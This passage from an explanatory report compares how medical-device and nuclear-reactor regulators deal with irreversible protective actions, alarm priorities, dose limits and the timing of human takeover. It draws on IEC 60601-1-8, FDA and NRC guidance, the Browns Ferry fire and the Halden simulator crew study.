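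The rules that depend on whether harm can be undone are mainly the ones that classify injuries to patients. Several rules already described concern the command or the machine instead, and apply whether or not the harm can be undone. Seal-in limits the operator's ability to cancel a protective action. The NRC expects a reset to leave pumps and valves where they are, and the FDA advises that a device should prompt the user about doses given by hand before it resumes automatic control. Both are meant to restore the machine safely.

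### Alarm priorities

The international standard for medical alarms, IEC 60601-1-8, combines reversibility with time. As revised by IEC's *Amendment 1* (2012), it requires a manufacturer that uses an alarm to control a risk to give the alarm a priority. The priority depends on what could happen if nobody responds, and how soon the harm could begin:

| Possible result if nobody responds | Immediate onset | Prompt onset | Delayed onset |
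|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Discomfort or minor reversible injury | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm |

Onset is immediate if people usually wouldn't have enough time to correct the problem by hand, and prompt if they usually would. Delayed onset takes longer still. Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2*, which reproduces part of the standard's published rationale, gives approximate times:

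- Immediate harm begins within seconds to several minutes, as when the heart stops.
- Prompt harm takes at least several minutes, as with most cases of high or low blood pressure.
- Delayed harm takes many minutes to hours, as when a feeding pump fails.

Onset means the moment of injury, even if the symptoms appear later. A radiation beam that stays on too long can injure a patient in seconds, although the burn may not show for days. The rationale therefore lists a sustained high-energy beam as an immediate problem.

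Irreversible injury gets a higher priority than reversible injury when the onset is prompt or delayed. When the onset is immediate, both get the highest priority, but a footnote to the table also calls for treatment devices to include automatic safety mechanisms, where practicable, to prevent death or irreversible injury that the device itself would cause. According to the rationale, some hazards develop so fast that a person would respond too late even to a well-designed alarm, which makes automatic mitigation "highly desirable, if not essential".

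The footnote doesn't cover harm from the patient's illness. A heart monitor that detects a stopped heart has to alert someone, but the footnote doesn't require it to restart the heart. According to the rationale, no equipment can protect against every hazard or every combination of faults.

The rationale advises manufacturers to give each alarm the lowest priority that the risk analysis allows, rather than treat every injury as irreversible and every alarm as high priority. Under IEC's *Amendment 2* (2020), a high-priority alarm means that staff should interrupt their work, a medium-priority alarm means that they should re-plan it, and a low-priority alarm means that they should allow for the alarm in future work. Too many interruptions can make alarms less useful. Har-El's *A.1 General guidance*, another part of the rationale, warns that many users respond to unhelpful alarms by disabling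 them or by setting limits so extreme that the alarms hardly ever sound.

### Two stopped pumps

The same fault can produce alarms of different priority. When a hospital pump stops without warning, for example, the priority can depend on whether the pump was giving routine fluids or a drug that supports blood pressure.

A patient who stops receiving routine fluids slowly becomes dehydrated. The rationale lists the onset of this harm as delayed, and staff can normally reverse it by giving more fluid. A reversible injury with delayed onset gets a low-priority alarm, which may not need a sound, because the standard assumes that someone will check the equipment from time to time. If nobody checks it, the alarm should rise to medium or high priority.

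The second patient, from the earlier invented example, develops dangerously low blood pressure 4 minutes after the drug stops, but a nurse needs 6 minutes to arrive and take over. Very low pressure can permanently damage the brain or kidneys, so the possible injury is irreversible and its onset is immediate. The alarm therefore has high priority, and the designer should also look for an automatic protection. A preset rate would help if only the sensor had failed, but not if the pump itself had stopped. A second pump that starts automatically might help in that case.

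If the nurse were already at the bedside and could start a spare pump within 2 minutes, the onset would count as prompt. The priority would still be high, but the case for an automatic mechanism would be weaker. The classification therefore depends on staffing as well as on the patient's body. A manufacturer that assumes a nurse is always nearby may misjudge the risk in a ward where one nurse covers many rooms.

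Under the 2020 amendment, some networked alarm systems let a nurse accept or reject responsibility for an alarm, and the system can pass a rejected alarm to someone else. If the nurse doesn't answer within a set time, the system registers that nobody is responding. This helps when an injury would be delayed, but each attempt to find another person takes time that a patient with an immediate problem doesn't have.

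Either pump may work again once someone restarts it, so a test based only on whether staff could restore the machine would rank the two failures equally.

### "Irreversible", "permanent" and "medically reversible"

Other device rules use similar words for different purposes:

| Rule | Wording | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation | "Irreversible deterioration" of health | The risk class of software before sale |
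| Section 803.3 of Title 21 (United States) | "Permanent" impairment or damage | Whether an injury is serious enough to report |
| FDA recall classes | "Temporary or medically reversible" consequences | How dangerous a product is when a company recalls it |

Rule 11, as the EU adopted it in 2017, covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The software is in class III, the highest, if those decisions could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in someone's health, and in class IIb if they could cause a serious deterioration or lead to surgery. Most other software of this kind is in class IIa.

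Section 803.3 defines "permanent" as irreversible but excludes trivial damage, so a small scar that never disappears might not count. An injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent impairment or damage, or requires medical or surgical treatment to prevent either, even if the treatment succeeds.

The FDA's recall classes take into account whether treatment can reverse the harm. Class I, the most serious, covers products with a reasonable probability of causing death or serious health consequences. Class II covers products that may cause temporary or medically reversible consequences, or that have only a remote chance of causing serious ones.

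Suppose a software error makes an insulin-dosing app recommend too much insulin. The user takes the dose and loses consciousness, an ambulance crew gives them glucose, and they recover fully that evening. Rule 11 would probably put the app in class III from the start, because a decision based on its advice could kill. Under Section 803.3, the user suffered a serious injury despite the full recovery. The recall class would depend on the error's likely effect on other users, who might be less likely to be rescued.

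Whether harm is reversible can depend on who is available to reverse it. The IEC's alarm table is based on what could happen if nobody responds, so a manufacturer can't lower an alarm's priority because it expects someone to respond. Calling harm "medically reversible" assumes that treatment is possible, but someone who loses consciousness at home alone may not receive it.

### Drug that nobody can withdraw

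A closed-loop device can give a second dose before the first has taken effect. As one possible safeguard, FDA suggests limiting the total treatment delivered over time, including any that the body hasn't yet responded to. For insulin, this means keeping track of how much is still to act:

*new dose = (current glucose − target glucose) ÷ effect of one unit − insulin still to act*

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 2.5 mmol/L (millimoles per litre) and acts evenly over 4 hours. The person takes 4 units with lunch at noon. At 1 pm, one unit has acted and 3 remain. Their glucose is 16 mmol/L and the target is 6, so they need 4 units in total to bring it down. Subtracting the 3 units still to act leaves a new dose of 1 unit.

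A controller that ignored the earlier dose would give another 4 units. The person would then have 7 units still to act, enough to lower glucose by 17.5 mmol/L from a starting point of 16. Some of that insulin would cover the food from lunch, but glucose could still fall dangerously low.

An hourly limit doesn't solve this problem. If the pump is limited to 2 units an hour and gives them all at once each hour, then just after the fourth dose the person has 2 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 5 units still to act. That is enough to lower their glucose by 12.5 mmol/L, even though the pump never exceeded its limit. For a drug that wears off in minutes, an hourly limit is too strict, because it counts doses that no longer have any effect.

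A limit on active insulin also helps when the sensor is wrong. With at most 3 units still to act, glucose can fall by no more than 7.5 mmol/L after the pump stops, whatever reading led to the dose. That fall would leave someone at 12 mmol/L with an acceptable 4.5, but someone at 8 would reach a life-threatening level unless they ate, so the limit reduces the possible harm without eliminating it. The FDA doesn't suggest a number for the limit, and some devices may not need one.

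### Do reactor rules contain a reversibility test?

US reactor rules appear to have no general test of whether an action can be reversed. Neither the General Design Criteria nor IEEE 603 requires designers to classify protective actions as reversible or irreversible, or requires a person to approve the irreversible ones. The rules rely heavily on time margins, safe states and guarded controls instead.

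A time margin lets people avoid or correct a mistake before it does harm. The nearest thing to a reversibility test is the NRC's condition that operators who switch emergency pumps to sump water by hand must be able to correct a mistake in time. But this condition applies only to that task, and it covers recovering from an error, not undoing a correct action.

Criterion 23 requires a protection system to enter a safe state when it fails, or another state that the designer has shown to be acceptable. The requirement concerns the state the plant ends up in, so a plant can meet it and stay safely shut down even if the owner can never run it again.

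Guarded controls make it harder to start an action by accident. A switch may need a key, or an operator may have to use two switches at once. These controls are the clearest sign that designers consider reversibility, because the usual preference is to make protective actions easy to start.

### Valves that open only once

Westinghouse's AP1000, a pressurised water reactor operating in China and at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, uses valves that nobody can close again after they open. The plant's emergency cooling depends on gravity. Water from a large tank inside the containment building can flow into the reactor only if the pressure there is very low, so the plant first has to release steam and water. It does this in four stages:

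1. After a leak, two smaller tanks begin to drain into the reactor.
2. When their water level falls far enough, motor-driven valves open the first of three release paths. The other two open after set delays.
3. When the tanks are nearly empty and the pressure is low, explosive charges open the fourth-stage valves. These connect the reactor's coolant pipes directly to the containment building.
4. Water from the large tank can then flow in and keep the core covered.

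In each fourth-stage valve, a metal cap seals the pipe until an explosive charge drives a piston that breaks the cap off. Nobody can cancel the action after the charge fires, and workers must replace parts of the valve before the plant can run again.

This irreversibility has a safety benefit because the valve needs no power to stay open, and no later signal or operator error can close it. At Three Mile Island, an open valve was the fault and closing it would have helped, but in the AP1000 sequence the open valves are part of the cooling system, and closing them could cut off the flow of water to the core.

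Opening the safety system's valves unnecessarily would be expensive because it would create a large break in the reactor's coolant boundary and leave the owner with a long repair. The reactor would be hard to restore, but if the rest of the emergency cooling worked, the core would stay covered and people outside the plant would be unharmed.

Despite this drawback, the fourth stage opens automatically, without operator approval, because the plant must handle its design-basis accidents for 72 hours without operator action. To reduce the chance of the valves opening by mistake, the designers tied the signal to low tank levels, low pressure and the earlier stages. To open the valves by hand, an operator must use two switches at the same time, and the command works only if the pressure is already low or the earlier stages have started.

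### Boron injection

If the control rods in a boiling water reactor fail to go in, pumps inject a boron solution as a backup, which absorbs neutrons and stops the chain reaction. An anticipated transient without scram is an expected upset followed by a failure to shut down. During such an event, the core can keep producing steam, and relief valves may send it to a large pool of water in the containment building. If the pool gets too hot, it can no longer condense the steam properly, and the pressure may threaten the building.

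An unnecessary boron injection does little direct harm to the public, but the owner has to clean the boron out of the water before restarting the reactor, which has given operators a financial reason to hesitate. Many plants start the injection system with a key-operated switch, and some of the valves that admit the boron solution are opened by explosive charges, like those in the AP1000.

The NRC's rule on these events is Section 50.62 of Title 10. As printed in eCFR, it requires boron injection to start automatically at two groups of plants:

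- those that received a construction permit after 26 July 1984;
- those with earlier permits whose designers and builders had already included the feature.

Other boiling water reactors may rely on an operator to inject the boron. The difference depends on the date of the permit and what the owner had already built. Reversibility can't explain it, because at both kinds of plant the boron is equally hard to remove and the pool can overheat.

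The final rule required more than the utilities had proposed in their petition. NRC staff told the commissioners that it required an automatic start instead of a manual one. It also required greater injection capacity at every boiling water reactor, while the petition would have required it only at plants not yet built.

The wording soon mattered in a licensing dispute over the Perry plant in Ohio. Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy (OCRE) had argued that Perry should have automatic boron injection. In a brief on the history of the rule, OCRE cited the provision on plants already built with the feature and asked for a ruling in its favour without a full hearing. The result would then depend on how the plant was built, and nobody would need to decide whether an injection could be undone.

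The capacity requirement applies whether the start is automatic or manual. The injection must control the reactor at least as well as 86 gallons a minute of a 13% solution of sodium pentaborate, a boron compound, in a vessel 251 inches across. Plants can reach the same result with a stronger solution or with more boron-10, the form of boron that absorbs neutrons best. It makes up about 19.8% of natural boron. In simplified form, the requirement is:

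*(flow ÷ 86) × (concentration ÷ 13) × (boron-10 percentage ÷ 19.8) × (water in the reference vessel ÷ water in the plant's vessel) ≥ 1*

A plant with the reference vessel and a 13% solution, but a flow of only 43 gallons a minute, would need boron with about 40% boron-10.

Injecting boron faster gives a human operator more time to make sure that the plant needs it, although the boron is no easier to remove. Suppose the reactor must be shut down within 30 minutes, and injecting enough boron takes 24 minutes at the lower rate. The operator has to start within 6 minutes. At twice the rate, the injection takes 12 minutes, so the operator has 18 minutes to decide.

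### Human approval or automatic action?

Waiting for a person to approve an irreversible action can also cause irreversible harm. Whether it is safer to wait or to act without approval depends on the probability that the action is needed, the harm from taking it unnecessarily and the harm from waiting.

Call the probability that the action is needed *p*, the harm from an unnecessary action *C*, and the harm from delaying a necessary one *D*. If the person always makes the right decision, automatic action is better when:

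*p × D > (1 − p) × C*

If an unnecessary action does ten times as much harm (*C*) as a delay (*D*), the machine should act alone only when the action is more than about 91% likely to be needed. If the delay does ten times as much harm, the threshold is about 9%. Irreversibility usually raises *C*, which strengthens the case for requiring human approval. But *D* may rise by much more if the delay could end in a melted core or brain damage.

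Real people also make mistakes, which weakens the case for waiting. If the person would approve half of the unnecessary actions, the 91% figure falls to about 83%. It falls further if they sometimes reject an action that the plant or patient needs. The operators at Three Mile Island would have been poor judges of whether to start emergency cooling, because they believed the reactor already had too much water.

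With an insulin pump, waiting an hour before correcting moderately high glucose usually does little harm, while an unnecessary dose during sleep can kill. Strict limits on automatic doses therefore make sense, and requiring the wearer to confirm large ones may too. When glucose is falling fast, delaying suspension of insulin could be dangerous and a short unnecessary suspension usually isn't, so the pump can suspend delivery without waking anyone.

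The balance can also change during an event. At a boiling water reactor whose control rods have failed to insert, waiting is less risky while the containment pool is cool than once it starts to heat up. Emergency procedures typically tell operators to inject boron before the pool reaches a set temperature. Operators can use the early minutes to try other ways of inserting the rods, but they shouldn't keep trying until the pool is close to its limit.

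Designers can sometimes avoid the choice by dividing an action into steps. The AP1000's first three stages use valves that can close again, and the explosive valves open only after the water level keeps falling. Automated insulin controllers typically adjust delivery every few minutes, so one false reading results in only a small dose. A dose for a whole meal lacks this protection because most of the insulin may be in the body before the sensor detects a mistake.

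## How do regulators test whether a person can act in time?

Regulators compare the time available to act with the time people need, and expect a margin between the two. For reactors, the NRC's detailed method starts with written estimates and ends with crew trials on a simulator. The FDA asks device manufacturers to show that users can respond when a device requires them to, but sets no numerical margin. Both fields rely on fairly small tests to represent events that people may never face in practice.

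### Why an average isn't enough

The basic test for a manual action is:

*time required + margin < time available*

The time available depends on the plant or the patient's body, while the time required depends on the people who must act. The margin between the two covers errors in both estimates and mistakes those people may make.

Suppose a reactor crew must start a backup pump within 30 minutes of an alarm. An analyst allows 1 minute to acknowledge the alarm, 6 to diagnose the fault, 5 to work through the procedure and 4 to set the valves and start the pump, or 16 minutes in all. The most time-consuming mistake would be opening the wrong valve, which would take 8 minutes to notice and correct. With an 8-minute margin the total is 24 minutes, so the action looks acceptable. Five crews then try it on a simulator:

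| Crew | Time taken (minutes) | Time plus margin (minutes) | Under 30 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 19 | Yes |
| B | 12 | 20 | Yes |
| C | 14 | 22 | Yes |
| D | 15 | 23 | Yes |
| E | 24 | 32 | No |

The average is 15.2 minutes, or 23.2 with the margin, which would pass easily. Crew E also started the pump in time, but with only 6 minutes left. If it had opened the wrong valve, it would have been 2 minutes late. The crew on shift has to handle a real accident, so crew A's speed doesn't help when crew E is on duty.

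Under chapter 18 of the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2016), the crews' average time must be no longer than the analyst's estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available. The action in the example fails because of crew E. The average is still a useful check on the analysis. If all five crews had taken 18 minutes, each would have finished in time even with the margin added, but the estimate of 16 minutes would have been too low. The analyst might have made the same error for other actions.

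The NRC accepts a time margin equal to the longest time needed to recover from any single credible error. The plant owner can use another margin but has to justify it. A flat percentage could easily be too small. For example, 25% of 16 minutes is 4 minutes, but recovering from operating the wrong valve takes 8 minutes.

### From written estimate to simulator

The NRC's method covers actions that a plant credits in its accident analysis or as a backup to digital protection systems, and actions that its risk assessment finds important. It has four stages:

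1. The owner analyses the time available and the time required.
2. A separate group checks the estimate.
3. Crews carry out the action in an integrated system validation, a test of whether the people, equipment, procedures and training work together.
4. After approval, the owner monitors whether operators can still do it.

The analysis begins with a documented sequence of steps, which may come from the emergency procedures or from a task analysis (a breakdown of what people must notice, decide and do). A single instruction can involve several steps. To "start pump A" from a computer screen, for example, an operator may have to find the right display, locate the pump, check that it is the right one, open its controls, select "on", confirm the command and verify that the pump is running.

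Owners can use interviews, operating experience, mock-ups, computer models or expert panels to estimate how long each step takes. The NRC warns that expert judgement can be biased and that its uncertainty is hard to measure. Owners can also use the voluntary timing standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, but its time intervals come from work with analogue controls and may not suit digital ones.

Several rules limit how optimistic the estimate can be. The analyst must assume the smallest crew that the plant's licence allows, and add the time it takes to call in anyone else. The analyst must also assume that the crew can use only alarms, displays and equipment that would still work during the event. There must be enough time to follow every procedure that applies, including symptom-based ones if the accident is hard to diagnose.

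For complex changes and new designs, the NRC recommends a preliminary check by people who didn't do the original analysis, because they are more likely to notice unstated assumptions. They might talk through the steps at a table, walk through them at a mock-up, or use a simulator that reproduces part of the control room.

If the time available exceeds the time required by less than 30 minutes, the NRC reviews the action more closely and expects at least two methods of checking. Unlike the British 30-minute convention, this threshold applies to the spare time. For example, an action that takes 10 minutes when 35 are available leaves 25 minutes to spare, so it gets a closer review, but the operators can start it at once. An action still has to be evaluated even if a long time is available.

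### Choosing the crews and scenarios

Integrated system validation is meant to test whether a crew could use all the gauges and switches together in an accident. A designer can show that each gauge is readable and each switch is within reach without establishing this. NUREG-0711, the NRC's model for reviewing human-factors programmes, describes how to do the validation, with crews working in real time on a simulator that matches the plant.

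At an existing plant, all the operating crews take part in the test, and operators who need a licence must hold a current one for that unit. A new design may have no licensed operators yet, so the developer can use people who hold or have held a licence for the same general type of reactor. In that case, an NRC-approved test plan sets the number of crews. These substitutes know how reactors behave, but they formed their habits in other control rooms, which could make them faster or slower than the eventual crews.

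For work outside the control room, the people who would normally do the job must practise it on the real equipment or an accurate copy. The test has to allow for travel, poor lighting, locked doors and communication with the control room.

The scenarios must include the conditions in which operators might need to take the action. If the action backs up a digital protection system, for example, crews should face a range of software faults and failed displays.

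The NRC also has guidance for owners who want to run a plant with fewer staff than the older rules require, including how to find the busiest scenarios. The hardest period is typically the first hour, before extra staff arrive at the emergency centres. The analysis has to include side tasks that compete for the crew's attention and situations designed to provoke mistakes. The NRC calls performance "fragile" if a crew finishes on time but is too busy to cope with another complication. Too little work is also a problem, because operators who mostly watch automatic equipment may stop paying attention.

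The full test needs finished procedures, trained crews and an up-to-date simulator, so at a new plant it may not happen until shortly before the owner loads the fuel. The NRC can therefore approve a design based on the analysis and the preliminary check, and require the owner to pass the full test later. If a crew fails the full test, the owner has to change the design, repeat the analysis and the test, and resubmit both. The NRC also expects the owner to consider automating the action if no manual approach works. Automation may be expensive by then, which is a good reason to take the preliminary check seriously.

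After approval, the owner doesn't have to repeat the full test but must track whether operators can still perform the action, for example through its regular training programme. It keeps the results on site for inspectors. It must also protect the relevant procedure steps from accidental changes and make sure its designers know which actions the plant's safety depends on.

A small change can make a passing crew fail. Suppose retraining cuts crew E's time from 24 minutes to 20, so that it passes with a total of 28 minutes, including the margin. If a new display later adds 3 minutes to the diagnosis, the total rises to 31 and the crew no longer passes. Without monitoring, the owner might not find out until an accident happens.

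### The dispute over manual actions during fires

A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama led the NRC to try to write a time margin into a regulation. A worker was using a candle to look for air leaks when the flame ignited the seal around some cables. The fire destroyed more than 1,600 cables, including cables for redundant safety equipment. Operators kept the reactors cool by working some equipment by hand and rigging temporary wiring.

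In 1980 the NRC responded with physical requirements for older plants. If cables for redundant shutdown equipment run through the same area, the owner must protect them in one of three ways:

- a barrier that can withstand fire for 3 hours;
- a gap of more than 20 feet with nothing combustible in it, plus fire detectors and automatic suppression, such as sprinklers;
- a 1-hour barrier, plus detectors and automatic suppression.

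Many plants used a fire barrier material called Thermo-Lag, which turned out in the early 1990s not to last as long as it should in a fire. Inspectors later found that some owners, instead of replacing it, planned to send operators through the plant during a fire to work valves and switches by hand. The NRC hadn't approved these plans, and in 2002 it told owners that such plans broke the rule. The Nuclear Energy Institute replied that the plans were widespread and reflected the industry's understanding of past practice.

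In March 2005, the NRC then proposed to make manual actions a fourth option, as long as the area had detectors and automatic suppression. The proposed rule, *Fire Protection Program*, distinguished between feasible and reliable actions. An action is feasible if people can do it at all, and reliable if everyone who might have to do it can succeed repeatedly under the varied conditions of a real fire.

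The rule would have required at least one randomly chosen crew to carry out an action in the plant to show that it was feasible. One success is weak evidence of reliability, so the rule would also have required extra time. The NRC looked for data on how much extra time was enough, found nothing suitable and convened a panel of experts. They recommended that the time available be at least twice the time the crew took in the demonstration, so an action that took 15 minutes would need at least 30.

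The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2004), a draft guide to the rule, listed reasons for the extra time. A valve wheel might be stiff, water and hoses might be on the floor, or the operator might be at the far end of the plant when the fire starts. People also differ in strength, memory and how they react to smoke or a breathing mask. The experts meant the factor of two to be a minimum, and it applied only if the demonstration was realistic.

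Doubling works less well for very short actions. If an operator takes 4 minutes in a demonstration, doubling adds only 4 more, which one stuck valve could use up. The NRC therefore asked for comments on adding a fixed minimum, such as 10 minutes, or using larger factors for some actions.

Testing a single crew can also miss slower crews. If the plant in the invented example had only 22 minutes available and happened to test crew A, which took 11, the action would pass, even though crew E would need 24 minutes and be too late. Testing every crew, as the NRC expects for other credited actions, would find this problem. The fire rule would have been stricter in one respect, because it would have required owners to repeat the demonstrations periodically.

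The draft guide also separated preventive actions from reactive ones. Operators take preventive actions as soon as they know where the fire is, for example by cutting power to a valve before damaged wiring can move it. They take reactive actions after something has gone wrong, such as a valve closing by itself. Reactive actions usually need more time because operators have to notice the change and work out its cause, using instruments the fire may have damaged.

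### The "Trojan Horse" and the end of the rule

Campaigners thought the NRC was rewarding companies for breaking the existing rule. In its *Comments of Nuclear Information and Resource Service on Fire Protection Program* (2005), the anti-nuclear group NIRS called the proposal a "Trojan Horse" that would undermine fire protection and enforcement. It said the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina had more than 100 unapproved manual actions. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, had opposed an earlier draft of the criteria.

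Laboratories can test a fire barrier in a furnace under standard conditions. NIRS argued persuasively that the NRC had given no comparable analysis for its claim that manual actions with sprinklers would protect a plant about as well as two of the existing options. The experts' factor of two came from judgement, so it couldn't replace that analysis. NIRS also objected that owners would no longer need individual exemptions, which gave the public a chance to challenge each plan.

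Other parts of NIRS's case were weaker. It quoted an NRC employee's warning about a "large jump in risk", but the employee was referring to abandoning the control room altogether. Under the proposed rule, operators could go out to work equipment while their colleagues stayed at the main controls. Thermo-Lag also showed that a physical barrier can fall short of its rating, although NIRS could fairly reply that furnace tests had exposed the problem.

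Browns Ferry supported both sides. Manual actions helped save the reactors, but the NRC's review group recommended better separation, barriers and sprinklers, not greater reliance on manual actions.

The rule failed for a more practical reason. The NRC had wanted to avoid reviewing large numbers of exemption requests, but NRC staff reported that companies said the proposed rule would probably produce many requests too. *Withdraw Proposed Rulemaking*, by Reyes, the agency's executive director for operations, recommended dropping it. The commissioners agreed in February 2006 (Vietti-Cook, 2006, *Staff Requirements*), and the withdrawal notice appeared on 6 March. The NRC said the rule wouldn't be effective or efficient. It didn't adopt the campaigners' argument that manual actions were inherently inadequate.

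After the withdrawal, NRC (2006) reminded owners that the fire rule still didn't list manual actions as a way to comply. Owners could apply for an exemption or switch to a separate set of fire rules based on estimated risk.

Much of the technical work survived in NUREG-1852, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (Kolaczkowski, 2007), which still covers both feasibility and reliability. NRC staff can use it to judge exemption requests. Owners use it too. One plant's evaluation, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, applies it to the plant's own fire plans, with estimates of how quickly smoke detectors would respond and photographs of the equipment operators would have to use. NUREG-1852 is guidance, so it doesn't make a manual action legal where the fire rule requires a barrier or separation.

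### Testing the users of medical devices

Device manufacturers use human factors validation to test whether people can use a finished device safely. The participants should resemble the nurses, doctors or patients at home who will use it, and should receive the same training. The test focuses on critical tasks, which are those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all.

For closed-loop devices, the FDA expects the tests to cover any user response that the fallback mode depends on. If the instructions tell users to recognise a danger and step in, the results should show that relying on users to do this adequately controls the risk, so a printed warning alone is not enough.

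Most of this testing is simulated, so a manufacturer can stage a dangerous fault without involving a patient. The manufacturer can connect the real device to a computer model of a patient. The model's blood pressure responds to the drug the pump delivers, and the sensor receives a matching signal. The manufacturer has to measure any delays the test equipment adds, because they could make the device seem slower or steadier than it is.

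To test the blood pressure pump from the earlier example, the tester could disconnect the sensor and time how long a nurse needs to take over. If the nurse starts at the bedside, the tester has to add the time it would take to walk there.

A small test leaves a lot of uncertainty even if nobody fails. If 15 nurses all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it was below 1%, the manufacturer would need to test about 300 nurses with no failures. Small tests are better at revealing common design faults. If a confusing button causes one user in ten to make a mistake, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 15 participants will make it, but the chance falls to 14% for a fault that affects one user in a hundred.

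What testers learn from a mistake can matter more than the pass rate. If one nurse in 15 misreads the screen, the manufacturer needs to know whether the layout caused the error and whether it would mislead others. The FDA also recommends surveys after the test to look for signs of complacency and automation bias. A nurse who completed every task correctly may say she never checked the reading because the device had always been accurate.

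The FDA warns that errors caused by automation may not appear until people use a device in realistic conditions. It therefore suggests that some manufacturers do their human factors validation during actual use, and that clinical studies record how users respond when faults occur.

### Rare events, fatigue and surprise

Each way of testing people leaves out something that could matter in a real emergency:

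| Method | Rare events | Tired people | Surprised people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert estimate | Any event the experts think of | Only as an assumption | Only as an assumption |
| Simulator test with reactor crews | Can stage them, as far as the simulator is accurate | Possible, for example on a night shift | Limited, because crews expect trouble |
| Fire demonstration in the plant | Can rehearse the actions without the smoke or damage | Mostly left to the time margin | Mostly left to the time margin |
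| Simulated use of a device | Can stage device faults | Possible, but hard to make realistic | Limited, because users know it is a test |
| Actual use of a device | Very few cases | Includes ordinary fatigue | Realistic, if a fault happens |

Studies of actual use show the most natural behaviour but the fewest emergencies. Suppose a sensor fails on average once every 500 hours, and a study follows 50 patients for 24 hours each. In those 1,200 hours, the researchers should expect two or three failures and have a 9% chance of seeing none. They can't reasonably disconnect sensors from intensive-care patients to get more data.

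A simulator can produce a rare accident on demand, but five or six crews can't show how often people would fail in one. Five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The recorded times add information, since a crew that finishes in 11 of the 30 minutes available is more reassuring than one that takes 29. Testing every crew also avoids missing a slow one, but each crew may have faced the scenario only once and could do worse on another day. One plant's validation is therefore far too small to confirm the NRC's old assumption that stressed operators fail once in 100 attempts.

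Fatigue is easier to include in a test than surprise. The NRC's guidance on workload recommends including night shifts and repetitive tasks "to the extent possible", and a plant owner could schedule simulator sessions at 4 am. The months of uneventful work that come before a real alarm are much harder to recreate. People in a simulator expect something to fail, so the test probably underestimates how long they would take to notice a real failure. Medical device users tested soon after training may also notice failures sooner than they would in normal use, especially if the trainer has just shown them how the automation can fail.

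The time margin has to cover whatever the test leaves out, and it may be too small for two problems at once. In the pump example, crew D took 15 minutes and had an 8-minute margin for a mistake. If the crew spent 8 minutes doubting a real alarm and then opened the wrong valve, it would need 31 minutes and miss the 30-minute limit.

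## How well do people take over in practice?

Trained reactor crews usually take over in time when an accident resembles one they have practised and their instruments are accurate. When an instrument gives a misleading reading or a second problem competes for their attention, many act late, although some plants give them enough time to recover. The medical evidence covers more people, but much of it is observational, meaning researchers did not assign people to groups at random, so other causes may explain the results.

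### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people the hardest tasks and takes away their practice. Designers automate what they know how to specify. The operator keeps whatever remains, mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it can't cope. Bainbridge gave several reasons to expect people to do this badly:

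- Manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may handle the controls like a beginner.
- Diagnosis depends on knowing what the process has been doing recently, and someone who takes over suddenly needs time to find out.
- People can't watch closely for long when almost nothing happens.
- A takeover usually comes when something has gone wrong, so it needs more skill than ordinary operation.

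Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Simulators help, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has imagined. She also argued that if designers chose a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, a person can't check each of its decisions as it happens.

This argument is a prediction, and how far it applies depends on whether training can replace everyday practice. Reactor operators rehearse emergencies on simulators throughout their careers, while most people who use insulin pumps have no comparable training.

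### Fourteen crews at Halden

The International HRA Empirical Study tested licensed reactor operators on a full simulator in Halden, Norway. HRA, or human reliability analysis, estimates how likely people are to fail at a task. In its final report, the NRC describes 14 crews from one plant, each of which faced a simple and a complex version of two accidents. Because the same crews ran both versions, differences in skill between crews can't explain why one version went worse. The researchers also varied the order to limit the effect of learning.

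In the first accident, a tube bursts in one of the three steam generators, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water to make steam for the turbine. Radioactive water leaks into that second supply, and the crew must find the damaged generator and close it off. In the simple version, radiation alarms point to the leak. In the complex version, a steam pipe breaks at the same moment and the radiation readings fail.

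In the second accident, the steam generators lose their water supply and begin to boil dry. If the crew can't restore the supply, it must cool the core by "bleed and feed", which means opening relief valves and pumping water through the reactor itself. The procedure tells operators to start when the level falls below 12% in two of the three generators, or when the reactor pressure gets too high. In the complex version, two of the three level gauges stuck at 14% and 16%, so they could never show that the first condition had been met. A weak pump also gave the crews false hope of restoring the normal supply.

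| Task | Deadline | Failed, simple version | Failed, complex version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close off the damaged steam generator | 20 minutes (simple) or 25 minutes (complex) | 1 of 14 crews | 7 of 14 crews |
| Cool the reactor quickly | 15 minutes from that step in the procedure | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor pressure quickly | 15 minutes from that step in the procedure | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
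| Start bleed and feed | Before the steam generators are empty | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Simulator problems left only ten crews to analyse for the second accident.

The seven crews that started bleed and feed late did so 4 to 24 minutes after the generators had emptied. All seven still met a second deadline, set at 25 minutes after the generators emptied, which was a rough estimate of when core damage would begin. The extra time helped partly because, once the generators were empty, the level readings ran flat at different heights on the trend displays, which made the broken gauges easier to recognise.

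Only one of the three successful crews started on time because it had worked out that the gauges were wrong. The other two had unintentionally raised the reactor pressure, which met the procedure's other condition. An expert who scored each crew from 1 to 5 gave the crew with the correct diagnosis a 1 because it waited too long to act on that diagnosis.

Two of the late crews show that escalating a doubt to someone with more authority helps only if that person has attention to spare for it. In one crew, the operators suspected the gauges, but the shift supervisor disagreed, and the crew started bleed and feed 7 minutes late. In the other, the supervisor knew the readings were suspect, but the crew kept trying to restore the normal water supply.

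The results only partly fit Bainbridge's argument. These crews practised bleed and feed once every six years, yet all ten managed it in the simple version of the scenario. They trained for a burst tube twice a year, but half still missed the deadline when other faults disguised the burst. Rare practice may have worsened performance in the complex cases, but it mattered less than whether the indications matched what the crews had learned to expect.

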